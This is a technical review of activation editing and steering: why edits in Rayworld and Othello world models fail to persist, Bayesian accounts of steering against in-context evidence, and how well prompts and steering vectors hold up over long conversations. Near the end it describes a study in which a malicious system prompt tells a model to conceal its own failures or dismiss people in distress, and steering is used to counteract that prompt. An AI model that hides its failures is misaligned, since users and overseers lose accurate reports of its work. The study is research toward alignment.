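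The discs also moved fairly little during the test. At Rayworld's speeds, a disc travels between 0.75 and 1.8 units in 15 steps, about one or two times its own width. The model can take in 39 frames, so the test ended before any of the rewritten frames dropped out of its input.

### How many frames have to change?

A separate control comes closer to a pure history edit. Brodjian and colleagues rendered frames of the edited world with the simulator and put them in place of the last one, two or three frames of the original history. They made no activation edit, and scored the next prediction:

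| Edit | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last frame | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Replace the last two frames | +0.36 | 0.55 |
| Replace the last three frames | +0.63 | 0.68 |
| Inverse-map write, original history | +0.59 | 0.66 |
| Patch from the edited world's full history | +0.91 | 0.84 |

Three accurate frames did slightly better than the inverse map, even though all the older frames still showed the old path. One likely reason is that a single frame shows where the disc is but not how it is moving. Two frames give a displacement, but a disc at depth 8 that moves 0.1 units sideways per frame shifts by only about one and a half rays, so a third frame should make the estimate of its motion less coarse.

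Replacing one frame gives the model almost the same kind of input as a one-shot activation edit does, with many frames of the old path followed by one that shows the disc in its new place. Yet the next prediction scored −0.09 after the frame replacement and −0.63 after the activation edit. The two tests differed in the number of cases and in the quality of that one frame, which was an exact render in the splicing test and the model's own imperfect prediction after the activation edit.

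Frame quality mattered in another version of the control. Brodjian and colleagues trained a small network to draw frames directly from simulator states, and spliced its drawings into the history instead of exact renders. Two of these frames scored −0.22, three scored +0.09, and ten scored only +0.46. The small network's prediction error was about ten times that of the best possible predictor, while the transformer's was about 1.3 times. A history edit made of poor frames can therefore be weaker than a much shorter one made of accurate frames.

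The last row of the table is a counterfactual patch, for which Brodjian and colleagues took the activations at the newest position from a run on the full history of the edited world. The index rose with the depth of the patch, from −0.09 at the input, where the patch amounts to replacing the newest frame, to +0.41 after one block, +0.77 after three and +0.90 after six.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives an explanation that fits this rise. It discusses an earlier experiment with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves, in which researchers edited the model's representation of the board at the newest position only. The earlier positions still carried information about the real board, which passed into later layers. Editing at several layers worked better than editing at one. Similarly, the earlier the patch in Rayworld, the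 more blocks remain that can attend to frames of the old path.

After the eighth and last block, the output layer reads only the patched vector, so the patched model outputs exactly what it would have predicted from the edited history. The immediate score of a complete history edit is therefore also +0.91. That is close to the best this model can do. Its ordinary predictions score −0.93 because they match the unedited world about as closely as the patched predictions match the edited world.

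A complete and accurate history edit should also persist. Once every frame shows the disc on a valid new path, the history is an ordinary Rayworld sequence, which the model should continue about as well as any other. Partial edits are harder to predict. After the three-frame splice, the model's next output would add a fourth frame that mostly agrees with the edit, which might strengthen it. Small errors in that frame might instead let the older frames pull the disc back toward its original path. Brodjian and colleagues scored only the first prediction after splicing, so neither outcome has been measured.

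### Which part of the combined edit did the work?

The rewritten-history rollout differs from the one-shot rollout in its past frames, but both include the same write at the edit frame. A full comparison would cross the two factors:

| Past frames | Write at the edit frame | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Disc stays on the old path |
| Original | Yes | +0.61, then −0.63 one step later |
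| Rewritten | Yes | Edit holds for 15 steps in the figure, no score |
| Rewritten | No | Not reported |

Testing the missing case would show whether the rewritten frames can start the new path on their own. It matters less for the later steps, because the final write directly affects only one prediction, and the model makes every later prediction from frames alone. The frames must therefore have kept the disc on its new path from the second step of the rollout onward. One of those frames came from the final write, but the one-shot result shows that a single such frame is not enough to keep it there.

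A larger complication is that each new frame was produced by an inverse-map write, so rewriting 20 frames took about 20 activation edits, while the one-shot edit took one. The result supports the claim that an edit lasts when the history is consistent with it, but it doesn't show that history edits last longer than activation edits given the same number of interventions. A fairer comparison would be with a method that writes the correct state at every step of the rollout and leaves the old frames unchanged. Brodjian and colleagues suggest using a simulator to drive a model continuously in this way, but they do not test it against history rewriting.

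### Where the method would be harder to use

Running the motion backward gives a single past in Rayworld because velocities are constant. In a world with friction or collisions, several pasts could lead to almost the same present, or small errors could grow as the calculation ran backward. In Othello, many games can end on the same board, so the editor would have to choose one, and no legal game leads to some edited boards.

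Even in Rayworld, a valid target does not guarantee a valid history. The teleport rules require the disc to be clear of the walls and the other disc only at the edit frame. A disc moving at top speed covers nearly 2.3 units in 19 frames, so its calculated path could have crossed a wall or the other disc earlier, and the training data contain no such sequences.

Brodjian and colleagues also report that the rewritten frames drift from the true renders, and that these errors may compound over longer runs. Each frame depends on the ones rewritten before it, so an early mistake can affect all the rest. The splicing results with poorly drawn frames suggest that this drift could also weaken the edit. The evidence on persistence comes from one transformer architecture and a small set of cases, and Brodjian and colleagues note that recurrent or diffusion models may behave differently.

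### If the edited activations stayed in the cache

In Rayworld, the one-shot edit could affect later frames only through the frame it produced. No published test appears to have kept the edited cache entry in Rayworld and scored the next frames. Keeping it might help only a little, because an edit after the sixth block, where the inverse map worked best, can change the keys and values of only the last two blocks. An edit after the third block would change those of five blocks, but its immediate effect is weaker.

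One of the Othello tests edited the activations at an earlier position. In this test, which used adjacent placement and no flipping, Brodjian and colleagues wrote the edited board at the move that had placed the piece being edited. This alone did not edit the model's next prediction. Writing the board both there and at the newest position raised the inverse map's index from −0.03 to +0.40, so editing an earlier position can add to the effect of an edit at the newest one.

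Yao and colleagues provide the closest evidence from a rollout, using STORM, a world model that does keep its cache. In the cart-pole task, a one-shot patch improved accuracy by an average of 5.54 points 9 to 24 steps later. When they restored the untouched cache one step after the patch, the gain fell by 2.80 points. However, they patched the model's output logits (the scores from which it samples its next latent state), so the cache changed only when the model processed the edited result. The experiment therefore does not show how long a directly edited cache entry would last.

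## Why does a model return to what its history implies?

One step after a one-shot edit in Rayworld, the predicted disc was mostly back on its old path. A model that predicts by treating its history as evidence could behave this way without any special mechanism for undoing edits, because the edited output is only one piece of evidence against many older ones.

### Weighing the ball's history

Let c be the hypothesis that the ball moves right, c′ the hypothesis that it moves left, and x the history so far. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after reading x:

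p(c | x) = p(x | c) p(c) / p(x) and p(c′ | x) = p(x | c′) p(c′) / p(x)

Dividing the first by the second removes p(x), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the posterior log-odds. The right side adds the prior log-odds, which hold before any evidence, to the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better c explains the history than c′ does. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%. If the items in the history are independent once the direction is fixed, each one adds its own term to the log-likelihood ratio.

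Suppose both directions are equally probable at the start, and each observed step is three times as probable if the ball really moves that way. Each step then shifts the log-odds by log 3, or about 1.1, toward its direction. The history 9, 8, 7, 6 has three leftward steps, so the log-odds of rightward motion are −3.3 (a probability of 4%). An activation edit that adds 4 raises them to +0.7 (67%), and the model will probably output 7. If the edit then stops, the history has three leftward steps and one rightward step, so the log-odds fall to −2.2 (10%). With the rewritten history 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, the probability of rightward motion would be 99%.

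### Steering as a shift in the prior

Bigelow and colleagues apply this sum to language models. In their account, examples in the prompt add to the log-likelihood ratio and a steering vector shifts the prior log-odds, so the two effects add.

One of their tasks is sentiment classification with rotated labels. The model reads sentences from a financial dataset, each labelled positive, neutral or negative, but each label stands for a sentiment other than its usual one. The hypothesis c is that the rotated labels apply, and c′ is that the ordinary ones do. The prior favours the ordinary labels, and every rotated example is evidence against them. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations under the two labellings, and the outcome is the probability the model gives to the rotated label for a new sentence.

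The steering term follows from the assumption that a simple classifier can read the log-odds of concept c from an activation v as d·v + b, where d is the concept's direction. Steering replaces v with v + m·d, where m is the strength, which raises the log-odds by m‖d‖². Bigelow and colleagues call this a change in the prior because the increase is the same whatever evidence the input contains.

For the evidence term, they assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for each label it gets wrong. All the examples fit c, so the evidence for c should grow in proportion to their number, N. Earlier experiments had found that additional examples help less and less, following a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply N by a discount proportional to N^(−α). The equation they fit is

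log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The four fitted numbers are a, the effect of one unit of steering; b, the log-odds with no steering and no examples; γ, the scale of the evidence; and α, which sets how quickly additional examples lose value.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and five sets of yes-or-no questions, with between 0 and 128 examples in the prompt. For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the model's answers over 100 randomly drawn prompts, which gave 725 averages per question set. They fitted the equation to most of the strengths and used it to predict the rest, usually holding out three neighbouring strengths at a time. Across the five sets, the mean correlation between these held-out predictions and the model's probabilities was 0.98. On the rotated labels it was 0.96, although the model switched only after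 many more examples. The correlations for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B were 0.97 to 0.98.

A correlation over the whole grid is an easy test, because the model's probability stays near 100% in much of it. Predicting how many examples the model needs to reach 50% is harder. The correlations for that switch point were 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.97 for Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen, so the equation also predicts well where behaviour is changing.

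The equation covers only moderate steering. At large strengths, the model's answers approached chance even after many examples, and the fits used 29 of the 33 strengths tried. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The good fit doesn't show that the model stores anything like a prior that steering changes, because any term that stayed constant as examples accumulated would fit equally well.

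### A fixed shift against growing evidence

Steering can also work against the examples. Take the rotated-label task with made-up values a = 2, b = −2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and steer towards the ordinary labels with m = −1. The log-odds of the rotated label are −2 + √N without steering and −4 + √N with it:

| Rotated examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, steered | Probability |
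|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | −2 | 12% |
| 9 | +1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| 16 | +2 | 88% | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | +3 | 95% | +1 | 73% |
| 36 | +4 | 98% | +2 | 88% |

Behaviour switches where the log-odds cross zero. Solving the equation for that point gives

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

which is 4 examples without steering and 16 with it. The steering is just as strong at the 36th example as at the first, but by then the evidence against it has grown from nothing to 6 units. Doubling the strength to m = −2 moves the switch to 36 examples. Because later examples add less, the second unit of steering delays the switch by 20 examples, while the first delayed it by 12. If evidence grew in direct proportion to N, each unit would delay it by only two.

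In this equation, evidence from the history eventually outweighs any constant shift, because γN^(1−α) grows without limit when α is below 1. That conclusion depends on how the model weighs old evidence. Every example in these experiments pointed the same way, so the equation has no term for the order of the evidence. Order matters when a recent edit contradicts an older history.

### Seventeen old frames and three new ones

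Results from Rayworld suggest that the order of frames matters, not just how many support each path. In the splicing test, three accurate new frames moved the next prediction most of the way to the new path, even though the history still held seventeen old ones. If only the number of frames mattered, the prediction should have stayed closer to the old path. The number alone could explain why the disc returns to its old path after a one-shot edit, when there are about twenty old frames and one new one, but it doesn't explain the splicing result.

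A rough calculation shows that new frames affect the output far out of proportion to their number. A model trained on squared error does best by outputting the average of the possible next frames, weighted by probability. If its output blends a share w of the edited world's frame with 1 − w of the unedited one, the Edit Index is 2w − 1. If all twenty frames counted equally, one new frame would give an index of −0.90 and three would give −0.70. The measured values were −0.09 and +0.63, which correspond to shares of 46% and 82%.

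Discounting older frames brings the blend much closer to the measured scores. If each frame counts 0.56 times as much as the one after it, the blend gives indexes of −0.12, +0.37 and +0.65 for one, two and three new frames, all within 0.03 of the measured values. Brodjian and colleagues did not fit such a discount, and three scores can't establish one. A model that estimated position and velocity mostly from the last few frames could produce the same scores.

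Recency alone doesn't explain the reversal after a one-shot activation edit either. That score of −0.63 means the new frame had a share of only 19%, less than half of what the discount predicts. The frame's poorer quality probably mattered too.

Bayes' rule can't predict how a model will respond to a spliced history in Rayworld. The frames contain no noise and the discs never jump, so no valid path could produce such a history. Its likelihood is zero under every hypothesis, so the posterior odds are zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The model's response depends instead on how its training generalises to impossible inputs.

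### How language models discount old evidence

Language models can discount older evidence too. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models 100 coin flips, with a 75% probability of heads for the first 50 and 25% for the rest. The researchers compared each model's predictions with those of a filter that keeps running counts of heads and tails and multiplies both by a discount before adding each new flip. With a discount of 1, all flips count equally.

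The best-fitting discounts ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Instruction tuning usually lowered the discount, as in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.47, but it raised Mistral-7B's from 0.69 to 0.91. The last three flips carry about 90% of the total weight at a discount of 0.47, but about a quarter at 0.91. Three new pieces of evidence could therefore outweigh a long history in one model but have little effect in another.

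*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found discounts below 1 in all the models it tested. The tests used a die whose most common face changed halfway through and a series of numbers whose mean dropped from 2 to −2. Both studies fitted their filters to sequences that changed. A Bayesian predictor that allowed for such changes would also give old evidence less weight, so discounting isn't necessarily a departure from Bayesian prediction. The fits also don't show how strongly the models would discount evidence in a series that never changed.

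The form of the discount affects whether steering can last. In Zhang and colleagues' filter, the old log-odds shrink by a constant factor before each new item arrives. Suppose each new item adds 1 unit of evidence against a repeated edit. With a discount of 0.9, the total passes 4 units at the fifth item and can approach 10. With a discount of 0.5, it never exceeds 2, so a repeated edit worth 4 units would hold indefinitely, whereas under the power law it eventually fails. A one-time change to the log-odds would fade with either discount, and at 0.9 less than half would remain after seven items. Neither study steered a model, so these predictions from the filter still need to be tested.

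It is unclear what causes the discount. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's attention to a stretch of flips and the quality of its estimate. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past evidence and deviation from the fitted filter, but only for Llama-3.1-8B on the die task. In their introduction, they also describe attention and the quality of inference as decoupled, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

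Examples can also influence a model more than a statement does. When Gupta and colleagues stated in the prompt how often a coin landed on heads, models without instruction tuning mostly ignored the statement and kept the probability of heads at roughly 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Three example flips improved the estimates considerably. This suggests that changing "The ball moves left" to "The ball moves right" in a model's history may have little effect if the old positions stay in the input.

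A model can update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models (3 billion to 70 billion parameters) up to 100 flips of a coin with a fixed bias, one per conversational turn. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%. If this carries over to edited histories, a larger model might return to the old path more completely than the evidence warrants. The smaller models could also give visibly different estimates when the same flips arrived in one prompt. A Bayesian equation can therefore fit one model's behaviour well, but the fitted numbers may not transfer to another model or format.

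### The smallest summary that predicts equally well

A predictor does not have to keep its whole history. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) defines the causal states of a process as the smallest summary of the past that still allows accurate prediction. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow.

The ball's histories 9, 8, 7, 6 and 8, 7, 6 belong to the same causal state because both continue with 5, 4, 3. The history 3, 4, 5, 6 also ends at 6 but continues with 7, so it belongs to a different state. The causal state consists of the ball's latest position and direction, and the older numbers matter only for working out the direction.

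A causal state can be coarser than the state a simulator keeps. Brodjian and colleagues suggest this is why some simulator variables resist editing, such as piece colour in the Othello variant where a square's colour never varies.

A transformer has even less need to keep a complete state at its newest position. The causal state specifies what information the model needs for prediction, but not where the model must store it. Unlike a recurrent model, a transformer can attend to earlier positions again at every step and recompute the direction. An edit to the newest position may therefore change one prediction without changing the information the model uses for the next one.

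A transformer can form such a summary even though it can reread the history. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studies a transformer trained on the output of a process with three hidden states. An observer of the output can only assign probabilities to those states, and the possible assignments form a fractal pattern. The same pattern appeared in a two-dimensional part of the residual stream. This shows that the model represented the probabilities, but not that overwriting them would change its later outputs.

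Brodjian and colleagues found a more direct sign of a working summary in standard Othello. They blocked attention between positions from a given block onward and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Starting at the seventh block raised the loss by only 0.013 nats per move, while starting at the fifth or earlier raised it by more than 0.258. The newest position had therefore gathered most of the information it used from earlier moves by about the fifth block, where the inverse map also worked best. Rayworld had no comparable layer. But even the Othello model rebuilds its board for each prediction. At the next step, the new position can gather the board from the original moves, so an edit that succeeds in the middle of the network may not last.

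### Withholding the viewpoint

If a model keeps only what prediction requires, changing the prediction task should change what an editor can alter. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by varying the observer's viewpoint in Rayworld. Two disc positions may light the same rays from one fixed viewpoint but look different from another, so a model that has to prepare for many possible viewpoints must distinguish the two positions.

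In their experiment, every frame came from a different viewpoint. The input alternated between frame positions, where the model read a frame, and viewpoint positions, where it received the next viewpoint and predicted the frame seen from it. With one-step attention, a viewpoint position could attend only to the frame position just before it. That frame position therefore had to hold everything needed to draw the discs from any viewpoint, because the model had not yet received the next one. With full-history attention, a viewpoint position could attend to every earlier position.

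Brodjian and colleagues then edited the disc's position at the frame positions. With eight rays per frame, the Edit Indexes were:

| Training set-up | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Withheld viewpoint, one-step attention | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Withheld viewpoint, full-history attention | −0.79 | −0.61 |

With one-step attention, both probe-based edits met the study's standard for success, with Edit Fidelities of 0.41 and 0.37. With full-history attention, the gain disappeared and both scores fell below those for a fixed viewpoint. But with 128 rays, one-step attention raised the scores only to 0.20 and 0.14, which did not meet the standard. The inverse map worked in the one-step model only when Brodjian and colleagues wrote it at several layers at once, and it then scored 0.84.

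The full-history result could mean that the model didn't need to form a complete state before learning the viewpoint, or that it did form one but could avoid the edit's effect by attending to unedited positions. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the two changes in the successful version, because it has no model with one-step attention and a fixed viewpoint. In a different experiment, five fixed viewpoints, all visible in every frame, left the probe-based edits at +0.02 and −0.10, which suggests that extra views alone are not enough.

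These scores cover only the next frame. One-step attention restricts what the viewpoint position can read, but the following frame position still needs information about how the discs are moving. If that information comes from the original frames, the model could restore the old path. Brodjian and colleagues did not test this by running the edited model forward. For an edit to last, a model would probably have to build each new state from the previous edited state, without using the unedited inputs.

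### From single answers to rollouts

The belief equation has a similar gap. Bigelow and colleagues supplied all the examples, asked one question and recorded the probability of a single answer, so the model's answers never became part of its later input. The equation can predict how steering and a given context combine, but no one has fitted it to a rollout in which steering changes the context.

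Extending this explanation to rollouts gives a testable prediction. If we repeat the activation edit at every step in the ball example, each successful edit adds a rightward step to the history. After four edited steps, the history has four rightward steps and the original three leftward ones, so the log-odds are +1.1 even without an edit. If we then stopped editing, the ball would probably keep moving right. Fewer edited steps would be enough if the model discounts older steps.

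An experimenter could test this by steering a model for one output, then two, then four, and switching the steering off each time. The fitted equation would predict how many steered outputs are needed before the behaviour continues unaided. The prediction could fail if a model's own outputs affect its later behaviour less than examples supplied by someone else, or if a language model corrects what it has just written, adding evidence against the edit. Comparing the original key-value cache with one recomputed from the text would show whether the visible outputs alone sustain the behaviour.

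## Over a long conversation, does a prompt or a steering vector last longer?

A system prompt and a repeatedly applied steering vector both affect every turn of a conversation. Tests of 10 to 30 turns have given mixed results on which lasts longer. Some steering methods keep a topic in the replies longer than an instruction given once, but steering can also damage the text as the conversation grows. In one test, repeating the instruction at every turn kept the topic in the replies better than steering alone.

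### Twenty turns on Qwen3-8B

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues tried to keep a concept, such as islands or mathematical operations, in every reply Qwen3-8B wrote during 20-turn conversations. They tested each method in 30 conversations, six for each of five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The first user message was an ordinary request. The other 19 were fixed follow-ups that named no subject, so the model had to use the earlier conversation to understand them.

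The system prompt was a single line telling the model to focus on incorporating the concept. The steering methods edited each token during generation, and the program kept the key-value cache throughout. A language model then rated every reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and, separately, for fluency. The main measure is the share of replies that scored at least 1 on both. The figures below compare the average of the first three turns with the average of the last three:

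| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| No edit | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

Contrastive covariance steering is the paper's own method. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts activations so that their distribution resembles the target concept's.

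Every prompted reply stayed fluent, but more of them left out the concept as the conversation went on. Difference-of-means steering kept the concept in about half its replies throughout, but most of the text broke down into repetition. On persistence alone, it did better than the prompt, losing 1 point while the prompt lost 20. Its low final score comes almost entirely from lost fidelity.

The new method's lead over the prompt, 80% to 71%, is also less certain than it looks. The gap is about eight of the 90 replies in the last three turns of 30 conversations. The 90 replies cover only five concepts, and replies within one conversation are not independent. Xenos and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures.

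The measure may also have helped steering. A reply passes even if the concept appears only minimally or awkwardly. After the first turn, the judge did not rate whether the reply answered the user, so fluent text about islands could pass even if it ignored the question. On single replies, where the AxBench score includes relevance to the request, prompting beat the new method in all three models tested. In Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.03 out of 2 and the new method scored 0.84.

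Human ratings only partly support the automated judge's scores. In a separate study of 296 single replies, ratings from 23 people put the steering methods in the same order as the judge did. But for individual replies, the correlation between human and automated ratings was 0.55 for the concept and only 0.19 for fluency, partly because people gave most replies the top fluency score. The study did not include prompted replies, so it can't confirm the comparison between steering and prompting.

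Xenos and colleagues chose each steering method's settings on the first turn, but used one untuned template for the prompt. This favoured steering at the start but may have hurt it later, because a strength that gives the best first reply could be too high for 20 replies in a row. Difference-of-means steering might have lasted longer at a lower strength, though with less of the concept in each reply.

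### Removing what the concept's examples happen to share

The new method is meant to remove irrelevant features from the steering vector. For example, if the example texts about islands are mostly travel reviews, a difference of means will point partly towards islands and partly towards the style of travel reviews, and steering will add both.

The method first calculates the mean activation μ_c for each concept c, and then averages those means to get a grand mean μ_G. The target concept's displacement is δ_t = μ_t − μ_G. A matrix S_c records how far the examples of concept c spread from the grand mean in every direction. The method then forms

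A_t = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

where r sets how heavily to penalise directions in which the other concepts vary. It keeps the k leading eigenvectors of A_t, which are the directions where the target's spread most exceeds the penalised spread of the others, and projects δ_t onto them. The result is the steering vector.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents islands and the second represents travel-review style. The target's displacement is (3, 4), so the unprojected vector points more towards the style than towards islands. The island texts have a variance of 1 around their mean in each direction, while the other concepts have an average spread of 1 along the first coordinate and 20 along the second. With r = 3 and k = 1, the projected vector is about (3.7, 0.8), which points mostly towards islands.

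Xenos and colleagues tested this by building steering vectors for ten concepts from deliberately biased examples, about 90% of which came from one topic group. The bias cut the AxBench score of an unprojected vector from 0.565 to 0.306, while the projected vector scored 0.543. A cleaner vector might also cause less damage over many turns, because each edit adds less unwanted material. The 20-turn results are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it, because the methods also differed in strength and amount of tuning.

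### Steered tokens in the cache

A steering strength that works for one reply can become too strong later in the conversation, because repeated edits also change the entries stored in the key-value cache. A later token that attends to those entries receives some of the earlier steering in addition to its own.

A simplified calculation shows how the shift can grow. Suppose the edit shifts each steered token by α, and each layer above adds 10% of the average shift in the context to the current token. When the first steered token follows a long unedited prompt, the average shift is close to zero, so the token's shift stays near α. Once steered tokens fill the context, each layer multiplies the shift by 1.1. After ten layers it reaches 1.1¹⁰α, or about 2.6α, even though the steering strength hasn't changed.

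In this calculation, the cache can amplify the edit only up to that limit, however long the conversation, because attention passes the shift upward through a fixed number of layers. The generated text has no such limit, because a repeated phrase becomes part of the input and makes further repetition more likely. The repetition in the 20-turn test could therefore involve both the cache and the text.

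Kang, Liu and colleagues call the first process "KV-cache contamination" in *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026; summarised on the project page *Improving Activation Steering*). They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards different personas and measured coherence and trait expression over successive turns. Ordinary steering of the residual stream looked strong in single replies, but coherence fell as the conversation continued. Coherence remained stable in a control that used the same protocol but set the persona with a prompt alone.

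The control shows that conversation length alone did not cause the decline. It doesn't show that the cache did, because the steered model's own replies also stayed in the context. Recomputing the cache from the visible text would separate the cache's effect from that of the replies. In a similar test by Vitenko, cached traces of edits at paragraph breaks barely affected later tokens. That result may not apply to the persona steering that Kang, Liu and colleagues studied, where the edits may be denser and the outcome easier to shift.

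Their remedy, Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering, moves the edit earlier within the layer. It measures what a system prompt contributes to the output of self-attention and builds a steering signal from it. A gate then controls how strongly the signal acts on each token. The signal is smaller than an ordinary steering vector, and later computation can process it much as it would the effect of a real prompt. Kang and colleagues report that average coherence drift improved from −18.6 to −1.9 and that trait expression at turn 10 rose from 78.0% to 93.1%. The team tested its own method on one model, but the results suggest that the decline under repeated steering depends on how the edit enters the network.

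Direct cache editing suggests keys may be more fragile than values. In *Knowledge Packs*, adding a steering difference to both keys and values reduced the share of syntactically valid programs to 27%, whereas editing only the values could leave every program valid. Stored keys carry position information that values lack, which makes direct arithmetic on them risky. Residual-stream steering changes keys before the model adds position information, so it may do less harm.

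### Why an instruction can fade

A prompt can lose influence even though it stays in the context unchanged. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that attention to the system prompt declines as the conversation gets longer. That decline is not inevitable, because a model can still attend strongly to an old instruction when it is relevant.

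Length is only part of the explanation. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compared conversations in which users revised their requests with a control of equal length. In the control, the user stated the final request in the first turn and later confirmed that nothing had changed. The models' task scores were 0.778 when they received the request in a single turn, 0.734 in the control, and 0.469 when the request changed during the conversation. An early request can therefore keep most of its effect through a long conversation, though the user's repeated confirmations that it still applied may have helped.

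A model can also stop following an instruction without forgetting it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this case. Over several turns, a model develops a proposal while the user either says "Continue" or presses for changes, such as more novelty. The model must then restate its original constraints. The main measure counts the runs in which the model restates them with at least 80% accuracy but its final proposal stretches or breaks one of them. In these runs, the instruction is still available to the model, but something else has more influence on what it writes.

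A reminder can restore an instruction's influence. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit on the second and third turns as conflicting requests about style accumulated. When the user restated the limit on the fourth turn, the model complied again. This is only one conversation, but it shows an advantage of prompt instructions, which an ordinary user can repeat in a sentence.

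The wording of the prompt also matters. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested models as investment agents and found that GPT-5-Mini struggled to follow its goal under a vague system prompt but followed it consistently when the prompt stated the requirement explicitly. Most of the other models changed little. The 20-turn test used a one-line prompt, so it may understate how long a carefully written instruction would last.

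### Repeating the instruction as often as the edit

The closest practical match for a repeated activation edit is an instruction that the user repeats at every turn. *DIAL* (2026) reports results for both a single instruction and a repeated one. DIAL is a small trained adapter that reads an instruction separately from the conversation and decides, at each token, how much to change the residual stream. Its training target combines the model's predictions with and without the instruction in the prompt:

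p_α ∝ p_without^(1−α) × p_with^α

At α = 1 the target is the prompted model. The conversation test used α = 2, which exaggerates the instruction's effect.

The test joined ten unrelated requests into one conversation, with the same target concept throughout. Two automated judges rated the concept's presence from 0 to 2. When the prompt appeared only in the first user message, its score dropped from 1.44 on the first turn to 0.64 on the second and 0.20 on the tenth. DIAL's scores on the same turns were 1.55, 1.13 and 0.69. An unedited model scored 0.16, so the prompt had almost no effect by the tenth turn.

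The abrupt drop after the first turn may have happened because the model treated the instruction as finished, rather than because the instruction's effect gradually faded. That would have been reasonable, since the instruction was attached to one request and the next message asked for something unrelated. A system prompt covering the whole conversation would have been a fairer comparison.

Repeating the instruction in every user message reversed the result. The concept score on the tenth turn was then 1.27, compared with 0.69 for DIAL, and using both together gave 1.62. The input edit therefore lasted better than the activation edit when both acted throughout the conversation, though adding the activation edit still helped.

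That ranking applies to an adapter trained only on single replies. A second version of DIAL was trained with one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of its requests. Its overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 through all ten turns, roughly matching the repeated prompt, which scored 1.34 on the tenth. Much of the original adapter's decline therefore seems to have come from training on short contexts.

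*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) found no clear advantage for steering in a 30-turn test of occupational roles, which compared how quickly adherence to the role declined in 18 conversations. In a Qwen model, the decline under steering alone was not statistically distinguishable from the decline under prompting (p = 0.071). Combining the two gave the highest initial adherence but a faster decline, and adherence ended at the same level as with the prompt alone. In a Llama model, adherence declined more slowly under steering, but only 11.1% of steered replies succeeded on the first turn, compared with 44.4% of prompted ones, so steered adherence had much less room to decline. The test measures the rate of decline directly, but 18 conversations are too few to show that the two edits last equally long.

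A comparison also favours steering if the goal changes partway through and the old prompt stays in place. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the desired style during conversations of 8, 16 and 24 turns. It compared an initial prompt, a steering vector and its own method, which inserts keys and values built from a written reminder into selected layers. The score was the strength of the new style minus that of the old one. In the 24-turn conversations with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the initial prompt scored 0.344, the steering vector 0.497 and the inserted reminder 0.651. Judged quality was highest for the prompt (8.54) and lowest for the reminder (7.80).

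The comparison shows that hidden edits are convenient when nobody may add to the visible conversation, but not that they outlast a prompt, because a user could normally add a sentence asking for the new style. The steering vector also reduced quality only slightly here (8.37), unlike the difference-of-means vector in the 20-turn test. The two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't tell which choice prevented the damage.

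### Steering against a hostile system prompt

Most of the tests so far gave the prompt and the vector the same goal. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) gave them opposing goals. A malicious system prompt told the model to conceal its own failures or to dismiss people in distress. This prompt remained in the context while steering pushed the model towards honesty or compassion. The main model was Llama-3.3-70B.

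They compared one fixed vector with two selective methods. Both selective methods project each token's activation onto the steering direction and leave it alone if the projection ρ is above a threshold m. Below the threshold, the "target" method moves the projection to a fixed value on the desired side. The "mirror" method changes it to

ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 0 and α = 1, a token at −2 moves to +2, a token at −0.1 moves to +0.1, and a token at +1 stays where it is. The method therefore doesn't keep pushing tokens that are already on the positive side. At α = 4, the strength used for honesty, the token at −2 would move to +14, so the method can still shift the tokens it does change by a large amount.

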